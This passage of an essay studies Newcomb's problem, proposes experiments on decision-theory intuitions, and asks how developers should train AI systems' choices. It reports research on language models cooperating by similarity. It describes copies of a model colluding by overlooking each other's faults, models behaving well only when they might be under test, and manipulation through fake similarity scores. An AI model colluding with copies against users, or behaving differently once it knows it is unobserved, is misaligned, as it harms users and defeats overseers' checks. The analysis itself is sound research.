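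A similar experiment on Newcomb's problem would need at least two rules, because one-boxers and two-boxers can each appeal to an attractive one. Participants could say whether they accept "choose what leaves you better off whatever is in the box" and "choose what people who do well usually choose", and then see that the rules conflict in Newcomb's problem. Half the participants should judge the problem before they see the rules. If people side with whichever they judged first, the rule or the case, the experiment has measured their commitment to an earlier answer rather than insight.

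### Whether the better answer attracts those who understand

Slovic and Tversky also raised the idea that people who understand a sound principle more deeply should be more inclined to follow it. Keith Stanovich and Richard West (1999) developed this into a test in "Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making and the Understanding/Acceptance Principle". If people move towards an answer as they understand the problem better, that is a reason to think it the better answer. Stanovich and West looked for this movement by comparing people of different cognitive ability and reflectiveness, and by giving people arguments for and against the textbook answer before asking them again. Some textbook answers did well on these tests, but others did not, particularly in certain problems about how to use background frequencies.

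The two kinds of evidence can conflict. In their online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck gave participants ten puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants with below-average scores who had broken independence changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. So the better reasoners were less inclined to change their choices to follow independence. But people who had understood the instructions better were more likely to accept it in the first place.

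Giving the same puzzles to people who answer Newcomb's problem would be easy, but the result would be hard to interpret. If high scorers favoured two boxes, they might have seen more clearly that the contents are fixed, or they might have learned from such puzzles to distrust the first answer that comes to mind. That distrust would lead them away from one-boxing whether or not it is correct. A better measure of understanding would ask about Newcomb's problem itself, without assuming that either answer is right.

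### Varying one thing at a time

In the game-show experiments of *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, one-boxing fell by 51 points when the researchers added a sentence about the machine, increased the comprehension questions from two to four and changed the recruitment site. A factorial study could separate the effects of these changes. Researchers would recruit people from one site and randomly assign them to four groups, one for each combination of sentence or no sentence and two or four questions. Repeating the study on the other site would test the effect of the recruitment site.

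| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| One-boxing is lower with the sentence, whichever questions people get | The original story left people suspecting backward influence |
| One-boxing is lower with four questions, with or without the sentence | The questions change how people think, or whose answers count |
| The sentence matters only with four questions | People use the information only once they have thought about wrong predictions |
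| The four groups agree on each site, but the sites differ | The two sites attract different people |

Half of each group should answer the questions only after choosing, to help show why the questions matter. Questions asked later can't influence the choice, but researchers can still use the answers to decide whom to exclude. If excluding people who fail four questions still leaves far fewer one-boxers than excluding people who fail two, the original fall in one-boxing was at least partly due to who remained. If the fall appears only when the questions come first, answering them probably changed people's minds.

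The size of the study depends on how small an effect it should be able to detect. If one of the three changes had caused the whole 51-point fall, a couple of dozen people in each group would probably reveal it. If the three contributed equally, each would account for 17 points. Suppose, then, that researchers want to distinguish 35% one-boxing from 50%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of usable answers needed in each group is roughly

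(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 0.15² = 166,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard figures for a 5% error rate and 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives about 170.

Only 29% of recruits passed all the checks in the earlier experiments. At that rate, researchers would need about 590 recruits to get 170 usable answers in each group, or 2,360 for all four, which is enough to compare any two groups. If they only want the average effect of the sentence across both sets of questions, they need half as many, because they can combine groups. To find out whether the sentence's effect is 15 points larger with four questions than with two, they would need twice the 2,360.

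Leaving out the unrelated questions about the pill would lower the cost. However, recruiting more people would not make the 29% resemble the rest. The researchers should record everyone's choice and report the results with and without the exclusions.

### Asking what people think their choice can do

Even a perfectly run factorial study would leave the reasons for a choice uncertain. Besides asking what people choose, researchers could ask how likely they think the million is if they take one box, how likely it is if they take both, and how likely it is that their choice affects what is in the box. The answers would distinguish people whom a tally lumps together:

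| Choice | Thinks the million is likelier with one box | Thinks the choice may affect the box | What probably explains the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | yes | no | Reasoning that fits EDT or FDT |
| One box | yes | yes | A belief about influence, which may make one-boxing right under CDT |
| Both boxes | yes | no | Reasoning that fits CDT |
| Both boxes | no | no | Doubt that the prediction applies to them |
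| One box | no | no | Something outside these theories, such as curiosity |

If most one-boxers belong in the second row, Ninan was right that a suspicion of influence explains much one-boxing. If most belong in the first row, his explanation fails for them. If most lay two-boxers belong in the fourth row, their choices don't support CDT, because EDT recommends the same choice.

The usual prizes make it hard to measure a suspicion that one's choice affects the box, because a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to justify one-boxing under CDT, and few people can reliably report a probability that small. Researchers could instead make the visible prize a quarter of the hidden one, say $25 and $100. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, EDT still clearly favours one-boxing, which it values at $99, over two-boxing, which it values at $26. But someone who follows CDT would need to think there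 was about a one-in-four chance that her choice affected the box. If she takes one box and puts that chance at 5%, her suspicion can't justify her choice under CDT.

People may adjust their stated beliefs to fit a choice they have already made, and a question about influence may give them the idea. Researchers should therefore ask a random half of participants about their beliefs before the choice and the other half after it. A large difference between the halves would mean that the questions were changing what they were supposed to measure.

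### Two arguments and a second choice

Slovic and Tversky's design carries over to Newcomb's problem, but it would be improved by showing people both arguments. People would choose, read a case for each option in random order, and choose again. Other groups would read only one argument or an unrelated text of the same length. Supporters of each option should write the case for it. The researchers should match the arguments for length and difficulty but not for persuasiveness, since a sound argument ought to persuade more people than an unsound one.

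Researchers should count the people who switch in each direction, because the totals can hide these changes. Suppose that 60 of 100 people take one box at first. If 12 of them switch to two boxes and 12 of the 40 two-boxers switch to one, the split is still 60 to 40, but 20% of the one-boxers have changed their minds, compared with 30% of the two-boxers.

If confusion about causes explains most one-boxing, the people who switch to two-boxing after reading the arguments should be those who said their choice might affect the box, and few two-boxers should switch to one-boxing. If people are merely suggestible, they should follow whichever argument they read last, or the only one they read. If the disagreement is deeper, even people who understood both arguments should remain divided after reading them.

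Researchers could test understanding by asking each person to write out the argument she *rejects*. Supporters of that argument would then mark her version without knowing what she chose. This measure doesn't favour either answer. If the people with the highest marks moved mostly towards one answer, whether one-boxing or two-boxing, that would support it by Stanovich and West's standard.

Researchers could measure deference with a small addition. Before the second choice, they would tell some people that most decision theorists take both boxes, and others that most voters in large public polls take one. Both statements are true and neither contains an argument, so any difference between the groups would show how far people follow others. Researchers could also ask everyone, "Which choice seems right to you?" and "Which do you think is rational, all things considered?" A person who defers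 may answer the two differently.

### Following students through a course

Researchers could survey students before a decision theory course, at its end and a few years later to learn whether understanding, teaching or selection explains why most specialists take both boxes. They would need a comparison group taking another philosophy course, since people's answers may change over time anyway.

If selection explains the specialists' majority, students who choose decision theory should lean towards two boxes on the first day, and those who stay in the field should lean that way more than those who leave. If teaching explains it, students should move towards their own teacher's view, so classes with a one-boxing teacher should move towards one box. Two-boxing would gain the most support if students in every class moved towards two boxes, mainly those who had learned to explain both arguments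 well. Even then, shared textbooks might explain the shift, because classes with different teachers often use the same ones.

Suppose that 20% of students switch from taking one box to taking two during the course and 8% switch the other way. Researchers would need about 150 students for an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance, so they would probably have to combine classes from several universities. They would also need a good number of teachers, because with only three they could tell that opinions changed but not whether the teachers' own views mattered.

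### Unfamiliar cases for specialists

Since most decision theorists have a settled opinion about Newcomb's problem, researchers could give them new cases with the same structure but without its familiar details. In one such case, your aunt signed a sealed will years ago that leaves her house either to you or to a charity. She wanted it to go to someone who isn't greedy, and she was an excellent judge of character. At her funeral, her solicitor offers you a small cash gift from another relative. People who refuse gifts like this have nearly always turned out to inherit, but refusing can't change the will.

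A decision theorist may quickly recognise this story as a version of Newcomb's problem. After she gives her verdict, the researchers should therefore ask her whether the case reminded her of a known problem and what she thinks each theory recommends. They should also mix in cases where EDT and CDT agree, and vary details that shouldn't matter, such as whether the story describes accepting the gift or giving it up.

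If specialists have learned to judge what matters in a case, their verdicts should stay the same more reliably than those of clever newcomers when the wording or order of the cases changes. If they are applying a theory and reporting the result as an intuition, their verdicts should match the theory mainly in cases they recognise. If their verdicts match it just as often in cases they don't recognise, this test can't show whether they have learned to see something real or have absorbed the theory so thoroughly that they apply it without noticing.

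Few specialists are available, but researchers could learn more from a small group by giving each person a dozen or more cases and comparing that person's answers across the cases.

### Keeping a record of first impressions

DiGiovanni asked for evidence that people's verdicts are good at predicting reasons they haven't yet found. To collect it, researchers could ask decision theorists to record their first reaction to each new case, with a probability that it will survive careful analysis. Some years later, people who don't know those reactions would study the published arguments and judge which verdict is better supported. About nine in ten of the reactions given a 90% probability should have survived. If only six in ten did, a strong first reaction to the next case would deserve much less trust.

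A record made in advance matters because people remember and publish selectively. Savage famously changed his mind about Allais's lotteries, as Thomson did about the trolley problem, but people who quietly drop an intuition seldom write a paper about it. Lay people should record their reactions to the same cases so researchers can see whether training improves the predictions.

The weakness of this test is that its judges may share the decision theorists' intuitions, in which case a verdict may survive because everyone began with it and nobody looked hard for objections. Using two sets of judges, one of one-boxers and one of two-boxers, would show how much the results depend on the judges' initial intuitions. The record would be most convincing for questions that a proof can settle, such as whether a proposed rule ever recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another. But someone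 who is good at spotting such flaws may be no better than anyone else at judging whether to take one box or two.

### If informed people still disagree

Suppose a group of people pass all these tests. They know that their choice can't change what is in the box, and they believe that the prediction applies to them. They give the same answer however the case is worded, don't defer to anyone, and can state the opposing argument to its supporters' satisfaction. If 60% of them take both boxes and 40% take one, the tests have ruled out several kinds of mistake but haven't shown which choice is rational. Even if 95% agreed, it would take a further premise to get from "informed people judge that you should take both boxes" to "you should take both boxes".

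Stanovich and West's principle is a premise of this kind. It is plausible for arithmetic, where people who understand a sum better are more likely to get it right. But a one-boxer may think the causal argument is a subtle fallacy that attracts only people sophisticated enough to follow it. She would then expect better understanding to produce more two-boxers, and would see no reason to join them. A two-boxer could explain away a shift towards one-boxing in the same way. Either could be right, so the principle needs its own defence before it can settle their dispute.

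Another possible premise is that the rational choice for a person is whatever she would endorse after reflecting fully and without confusion. The tests would then bear directly on rationality, since they are attempts to find out what people endorse under those conditions. But if informed people remained divided, one-boxing would be rational for some of them and two-boxing for others. Many decision theorists would find that hard to accept, because they think the question they are arguing about has one answer.

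The psychologist Jonathan Baron rejects this approach and argues that philosophical debate alone should determine what counts as rational. He thinks a standard based on how people choose can't also be used to show that they choose badly. This is a good objection to letting the majority's intuition decide, but it is weaker against the tests described here. Philosophers who debate Newcomb's problem already appeal to intuitions, and it helps them to know whether an intuition depends on a misreading or on the order of two paragraphs. If a one-boxer learns that her intuition disappears once she stops suspecting that her choice could affect the earlier prediction, she has a reason to drop it, whatever anyone else thinks. If it doesn't disappear, she has learned only that this mistake was not the cause.

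## Whether researchers' intuitions should guide the design of AI

Informed people may disagree about Newcomb's problem indefinitely, but developers are already training AI systems that will face similar choices. They could train a system to give the answers that seem right to decision theorists, to the public or to themselves. Whether they should do any of these depends partly on which choices are rational and partly on what they want the system to do.

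### When a two-boxer should build a one-boxer

*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a forum post attacking FDT, says that decision theories are about which choices are wise, not how to program an AI. One reader called this "tendentious" and accused the author of trying to win the argument by definition. That accusation is fair if the distinction is meant to refute FDT. But the two questions are different, and two-boxers have particular reason to distinguish them.

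Suppose a causal theorist is writing a program that will face Newcomb's problem. The predictor will read the finished program before filling the boxes, and it predicts 99% of programs correctly. Her design affects the prediction, so under CDT the expected payoff is $990,000 for a program that takes one box and $11,000 for a program that takes both. She should therefore build the one-boxer, even though she thinks its choice to leave the $1,000 behind will be a mistake. If the predictor had filled the boxes before she started work, she should build a two-boxer under CDT.

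Similarly, when both boxes are transparent, a follower of EDT would take both herself, but if she were designing a program beforehand, she would want one that leaves the $1,000.

A program that follows CDT and can rewrite its own code has the same reason as its designer to make the program a one-boxer before the predictor examines it. So a developer who installs CDT in such a system may later find that it follows some other rule.

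Developers also care about people other than the system. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, cooperation is better for both players, but it may be worse for other people. Suppose one copy of a model writes software and another copy checks it for flaws. If the two "cooperate" by overlooking each other's faults, both may do well on the measure they were trained on, while the users get bad software. A developer who thinks it is rational to cooperate with a copy could still want her checkers not to do it.

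### Copies and tests

Newcomb's problem is hard to set up with people because nobody can predict an individual's choice very accurately. Software is easier to predict. A developer can run a copy of a program in a simulated situation, see what it does, and give the original access to something valuable only if the copy behaved well. By the time the original acts, the test is over and its choice can't affect the result. Neal's argument about simulations gives a follower of CDT a reason to behave well if it can't tell whether it is the copy, but not if it knows it has passed. A developer might prefer a system that treats the test and the real task as a single choice here, although she would not want her checkers to reason that way.

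Software agents also meet others like themselves. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out that two agents may share a design, run on the same large language model (LLM), or behave alike because their models learned from overlapping data. Users tend to pick one of the few best models, so the agents on both sides of an interaction already often come from the same model family.

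Copies of a language model don't always make the same choice, because they usually pick their words partly at random. If two copies each cooperate 60% of the time, and the random draws are independent, their choices match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. But both copies have exactly the same 60% probability of cooperating, and a developer who changes that probability through training changes it for every copy.

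An AI developer is in much the same position as Sjölander's policymaker, who imposes one decision theory on a whole population. Sjölander complains that philosophers often say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He measures performance by how well the agents fare on average, and shows that under certain assumptions no theory beats one he calls personal decision theory, in which each agent estimates what would happen to *her* under each act and picks the best. A developer could use this measure, but it counts only the agents' own payoffs, so she would have to add the users' payoffs.

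### How similar is similar enough

Two systems choose at the same time in a prisoner's dilemma, without communicating. Your own payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Let s be the probability that the other system makes the same choice as you, whichever you choose. Under EDT:

- cooperating is worth 3 × s
- defecting is worth 1 × s + 5 × (1 − s), which simplifies to 5 − 4s

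Cooperating is better when 7s is greater than 5, so s has to exceed 5/7, or about 71%. Under CDT you should defect however similar the two of you are, for the same reason as against an exact copy.

The figure of 5/7 is correct if a system that doesn't copy your choice does the opposite. If it instead copies your choice with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating is still worth 3s but defecting is worth 1, so EDT favours cooperating when s exceeds one third. A designer who accepts EDT and knows that two systems are "60% similar" still can't say whether they should cooperate until she knows how each behaves when it doesn't copy the other.

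A record of past agreement can mislead her in another way. Imagine that two systems have played 1,000 games. Both defected in 940 and both cooperated in 10, while each cooperated alone in 25. They agreed 95% of the time, but mainly because both nearly always defect. In the 35 games where the first system cooperated, the second joined it in only 10. Going by this record:

- cooperating is worth 3 × 10 ÷ 35, or about 0.86
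- defecting is worth (940 × 1 + 25 × 5) ÷ 965, or about 1.10

EDT therefore recommends defecting despite the 95% agreement. Its recommendation depends on how much more likely the other system is to cooperate if you cooperate than if you defect, which a single similarity score doesn't measure.

### A theory judged by its results

Functional decision theory appeals to many people who work on AI because it treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may run in several places. Yudkowsky and Soares set it out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) states the rule as choosing the output of your decision algorithm "that has the best effects across all instances of that algorithm".

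An agent following FDT considers each output its procedure could return and works out what would happen if the procedure returned that output wherever it runs, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. It then chooses the output with the best expected result. In Newcomb's problem, if the procedure returns "one box", then the predictor foresaw one box, so the million is there. In Susan's case, the lesion doesn't depend on what her procedure returns, so she may as well smoke.

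The argument for FDT also uses two other cases. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are dying in the desert. A driver who is excellent at reading people will take you to town only if he expects you to pay him once you arrive, when you will no longer need him. In XOR blackmail, a reliable predictor sends you a letter demanding $1,000. He explains that he sends it only if either your house has ruinous termites or you will pay, but not both. Once you have the letter, paying is evidence that you have no termites, but it doesn't affect whether you have them.

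| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | abstain | smoke | smoke |
| Dilemma against a copy | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| Hitchhiker, once in town | don't pay | don't pay | pay |
| XOR blackmail | pay | don't pay | don't pay |

Supporters of FDT think that its answer is best in every row. MIRI says that it outperforms CDT in cases like Newcomb's problem and EDT in cases like the smoking lesion and XOR blackmail. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) argues similarly, presenting counterexamples to EDT and CDT and a theory that handles both sets. A rule devised to give these answers would naturally give them, so the list is weaker support than correct answers to cases that the rule's inventors had not considered, some of which critics have supplied.

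### The unhappy father and the bomb

Yudkowsky and Soares count a pattern of behaviour as rational if it is good for the agent. Wolfgang Schwarz, who defended CDT in the psychopath button case, objects to judging choices by this standard in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes even when they are transparent, and like other two-boxers he denies that being richly rewarded for a choice makes it rational.

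FDT does badly by this standard in his procreation case. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Let a happy life be worth 100 to him, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0, and suppose his father was certain to do what FDT recommended. If FDT recommends having children, the man exists and is miserable, which is worth 10. If it recommends not having them, his father had none and the man never exists, which is worth 0. FDT therefore recommends having children. A follower of CDT with the same father would reason that he already exists, stay childless and get 100.

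*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a late entry in a long exchange between two bloggers, quotes a reply from one of them, Heighn. He calls the comparison unfair because the father in the story follows FDT whichever theory the son follows, so sons who follow FDT can't do better. If each son's father had shared the son's theory, the son who follows CDT would never have been born. This is a good reply to someone who uses the case to compare winnings, and it faces the same difficulty Greene had in deciding what to hold fixed. It is weaker against someone who thinks that a man who already exists has no reason to make himself miserable in order to have been born.

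The philosopher William MacAskill gives a starker case. You must take one of two transparent boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take Left you will burn to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor put the bomb in Left because it predicted that you would take Right on seeing the bomb. If it had predicted that you would take Left, Left would be empty. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. *Reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* retells the story with MacAskill's further conditions that you have a happy life, that you are the last person in the universe, and that nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

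EDT and CDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, even though you can see the bomb there. This makes more sense if you imagine choosing a policy before the prediction is made. People who would take Left pay nothing and almost never find a bomb there, whereas people who would take Right always pay. If your life is worth $10 million to you, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of 10,000,000 ÷ 10²⁴ dollars, far less than a cent. The title of MIRI's page expresses the underlying idea that by being someone who takes Left, you make it almost impossible that the bomb is there. But the bomb is there, and most people who hear the case feel that this should settle the matter.

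MacAskill also appealed to a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that when you are certain what each option will bring, you should choose the one that brings the most. In the forum discussion *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, another critic of FDT finds this principle obvious, and a contributor replies that it "rules out a wide class of desirable behavior". The hitchhiker may be an example. Once she is safely in town, she knows exactly what each option brings, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep her money. A driver who can predict this will leave her in the desert. Each side supports its principle with a case in which the other side's principle seems mad.

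For someone designing a real system, the bomb case may matter less than it does for a theory of rationality, because it depends on a predictor whose reliability no system could confirm. Let e be the chance that a bomb is in Left for some reason unrelated to the prediction, such as a faulty machine or a malicious prankster. A policy of taking Left then has an expected cost of e × $10 million, while taking Right costs $100, so Left is cheaper only if e is below one in 100,000. A system that follows FDT but sensibly doubts what it has heard about the predictor should therefore pay the $100 too, and the worry is a system that believes whatever people tell it about predictors.

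### Who will bell the cat

A theory can give attractive answers in every case and still be impossible to program. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, posted in October 2026, Jessica Taylor, who writes on LessWrong as jessicata, argues that FDT is such a theory. (In the fable, the mice agree that somebody should hang a bell on the cat, but nobody can say how.)

To compare outputs, an FDT agent must work out what would follow if its procedure returned something that it does not in fact return. Suppose a program, given a certain input, returns "both boxes". This is a mathematical fact, and you can prove it in any reasonably strong theory of arithmetic by following the program step by step. If you then assume that the program returns "one box" for the same input, you have a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including both that the opaque box is full and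 that it is empty.

FDT avoids this with a graph that specifies which facts would change along with the program's output and which would not. For physical causes, the computer scientist Judea Pearl explained how to discover such a graph by observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for facts about computations. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap and call it perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, though they describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". Levinstein and Soares also say that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of counterfactuals about a program's output and of when two algorithms are similar.

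Taylor thinks the problem is philosophical too, and that it has no solution because the required counterfactuals don't exist. If she is right, FDT is not well defined. Her objection applies to the precise 2017 proposal, not to every theory with similar recommendations.

Her argument helps explain why FDT can seem so compelling. People usually meet it through cases with an exact copy or a perfect simulation, where it is obvious what would change along with your decision. Suppose instead that the predictor uses a shorter program that has agreed with you on every question so far, or a model that agrees with you 95% of the time. People who found it obvious that you should "choose for all your copies" then discover that they have no view about what counts as a copy. Their intuition was about a special case, and it doesn't provide the general rule a programmer would need.

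Defenders have proposed ways around the problem. *Operationalizing fdt* tries to define the missing operation directly, starting from the hitchhiker. *Pragmatic fdt and predictors as game theory*, written by someone who describes himself as just barely a published academic decision theorist, accepts that FDT may have problems with its definitions but says that well-defined variants can do what it attempted. A correspondent whose comments MIRI published suggests that the difficulty comes from how people write down problems involving good predictors, and that standard methods give the right answer once the problem is stated properly. Any of these may be enough for a designer who only wants two known systems to cooperate, since she can stipulate that their outputs move together. But she would then be writing the desired answer into the description of the problem, and she could not use the theory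 to work out when the stipulation is correct.

(EDT has a related weakness. If a program can prove that it won't do something, the probability that it does is zero, and the probability of anything *given* that it does is undefined.)

Even if someone solved the problem of counterfactuals, a programmer told to "use FDT" would still have decisions to make. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who can't communicate. Each can volunteer by paying $1. If at least one does, each agent who didn't volunteer gets $1 million, and the volunteers get nothing. If the agents have no way to differ, either all of them volunteer or none do, so none should, because if they all volunteered they would each lose $1.

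In a variant of this problem, each agent has a serial number from 1 to 1,000. In one version of FDT, an agent asks what to do given the number it sees, and loops thinks that nobody would volunteer, so everybody would get nothing. In the other version, which Yudkowsky and Soares said they preferred, the agent first finds the best policy for all the numbers and then follows it. The best policies have exactly one volunteer, which gives the agents an average of about $999,000 each. But there are a thousand such policies, one for each number, and the agents succeed only if they all choose the same one. Systems from two companies could both follow FDT and still leave everybody with nothing if the companies' programmers had made different arbitrary choices about how to break the tie.

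### What language models do when they meet themselves

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at the AI developer Anthropic, used questions written by language models to measure many traits of such models, including a tendency to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The models they studied are now long out of date. According to Kundu and colleagues, Oesterheld and others found in 2025 that more capable models tend to favour EDT more, and Anthropic reported the same trend in 2026 when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7.

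Choices in a game may be more informative than opinions about a famous puzzle. Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a single prisoner's dilemma. They told each model that its similarity to the other player was 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and ran each condition ten times. When they did not mention similarity at all, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected practically every time. With the scores, the models behaved very differently from each other:

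| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | none at 0%, always at 100%, with a sudden switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | none at 0%, always at 100%, with a gradual change |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | none at 0%, always at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | rose to 70% at a score of 80%, then fell to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | none at any score |
| GPT-4o | a mixture at every score, rising slowly |

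The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. This doesn't test the threshold of 5/7, because the payoffs were different. The averages that Kundu and colleagues report imply that mutual cooperation was worth 2 and mutual defection 1. Each percentage is also a rough estimate, because there were only ten runs in each condition. Claude's 70% is seven runs out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%.

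The models' written reasoning partly shows how they reached these choices. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence, as a causal theorist would, and so defected even against a player it believed to be 100% similar. Other models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would choose as they did, and used it to calculate an expected payoff. They usually assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect, and occasionally that it would do the opposite of whatever they did. The models rarely showed concern for the joint payoff in their reasoning, so the cooperation doesn't seem to have come from kindness. However, what a model writes before answering may not determine its answer, and Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning.

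Several results suggest that the models were not following any theory very carefully. Some cooperated less when Kundu and colleagues described the same information as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Three cooperated even when told that a score existed but was unavailable. Claude's strange fall in cooperation at high scores disappeared once the prompt named almost any test as the source of the score. In another experiment with five of the models, the prompt sometimes said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how a player will choose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised such scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%.

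The models also overestimated how similar they were to each other. Kundu and colleagues gave them questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, and calculated similarity scores from how often their answers agreed. These scores were so low that the models defected almost every time, for an average payoff of 1.02. When each model instead read another's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself, the scores were much higher and the average payoff rose to 1.62. The less accurate scores therefore led to higher payoffs. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use invented scores to manipulate deployed systems, and that similar agents might collude against users.

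Telling a model that it faces another copy of itself may affect cooperation less than telling it that the other player will reason as it does. Kundu and colleagues report that Za, Panos and Cuheln found in 2026 that cooperation depended on expecting shared reasoning, not on shared model identity. Followers of EDT and FDT should welcome that finding, since a shared name is no reason to expect the same choice.

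### Why a model's answer is not another vote

Someone might treat AI models' answers as independent evidence about decision theory, because the models can follow a complicated payoff table and have no professional stake in the debate. They might also apply the test that Stanovich and West proposed for human beings, and argue that if more capable models tend to give EDT's answers, then EDT is probably correct.

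A language model learned to answer from human writing, including philosophers' papers, game theory textbooks and thousands of forum posts about Newcomb's problem. A model that learns this material more thoroughly might absorb the arguments for evidential decision theory because they are good or because they appear often in its training text. Developers then train the model further to give answers they approve of. Even if this training never covers decision theory, a model rewarded for cooperating or for calculating expected values could carry the habit over to these problems. A trend among successive models from one company could therefore reflect better understanding or a change in that company's training.

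Nine models also count as fewer than nine independent sources, because they learned from overlapping text and some developers train their models on the output of others. If the average correlation between their errors were 0.5, the formula used earlier for decision theorists would make them equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent sources. Nobody has measured the actual correlation for these problems. Running one model 10,000 times would not help, because it would only measure more precisely how that model tends to answer.

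It would be worse if researchers trained a model towards their own view and later cited its answers as support. Models could still contribute to the debate by producing a new argument, or by finding a case in which a theory gives an absurd result, since people can check an argument without trusting whoever produced it. Kundu and colleagues likewise offer their formal account of how similar agents might choose as a contribution to the debate, and say they are unlikely to settle whether an ideally rational agent would choose that way.

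### What to train for

A developer might train a system to agree with specialists. Most decision theorists favour two boxes, so the system would probably follow CDT. Two such systems would each get 1 instead of 3 in the dilemma above, even if they were exact copies. Specialists might reply that rational agents can do worse in awkward situations like this one. But the developer wants good results as well as rational choices, and it isn't clear that specialists' verdicts on these cases are more reliable than other people's. Almost no specialists support FDT, and a blogger quoted in *Pragmatic fdt* jokes that it has at most one academic supporter.

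Training towards the public's verdicts has a democratic appeal, especially for a system that will act for millions of people. But the public's answers seem to depend on how people picture the predictor, and a small change in an experiment's design went with a 51-point fall in one-boxing. A developer would first have to decide which version of the question to use. If she combined the popular verdicts (taking one box in Newcomb's problem, smoking in Susan's case and cooperating with a copy), her answers would be much like FDT's. She would still have no agreed rule for extending them to new cases, so the system would extend them in ways that neither she nor the public had chosen.

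People can read and criticise stated principles before the system acts. One argument earlier in the debate held that verdicts matter only as signs of underlying reasons. If so, a developer should train on the reasons. But principles that sound harmless can conflict. "Don't act just to get good news" and "take into account what your choice indicates about similar systems" conflict whenever a system interacts with a copy of itself, so the developer has to say which takes priority. General principles also have consequences that nobody notices until someone thinks of a specific case, such as the one with a bomb in a box.

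Developers may do better to leave the general theory open and decide how a system should behave in particular kinds of cases. In most tasks CDT, EDT and FDT agree, so a developer rarely needs to choose between them. Where they disagree, she can often decide by asking what she wants from the system. She may want agents that belong to different users to cooperate when they have good evidence that they will choose alike. She may also want a system that checks the work of its own copy to report faults as readily as it would in a stranger's work. She can require both without believing that either follows from the correct theory of rational choice.

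An AI system will have some tendency in these cases even if its developer leaves the choice of decision theory open. The nine models in the similarity experiment had very different tendencies, whether or not anybody intended them. A developer with no official view therefore needs to measure what her training has produced, and to repeat the measurement with new wordings and false similarity scores. She also needs to test more than two players, since cooperation became much harder for the models in larger groups. Anthropic measured such attitudes in its evaluation of Opus 4.7, though measuring a tendency is different from deciding what it should be.

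If a developer can revise a system's rules at any time, other people and systems have less reason to rely on its cooperation, and some of the benefits of being predictable disappear. In the hitchhiker case, for example, the driver stops only if he can count on the passenger to pay later. The developer could reduce this problem by announcing changes in advance and honouring arrangements the system has already made. But a promise never to revise the rules would be valuable only if she had chosen them well, and she has no reliable way yet of knowing whether she has done so for Newcomb's problem.
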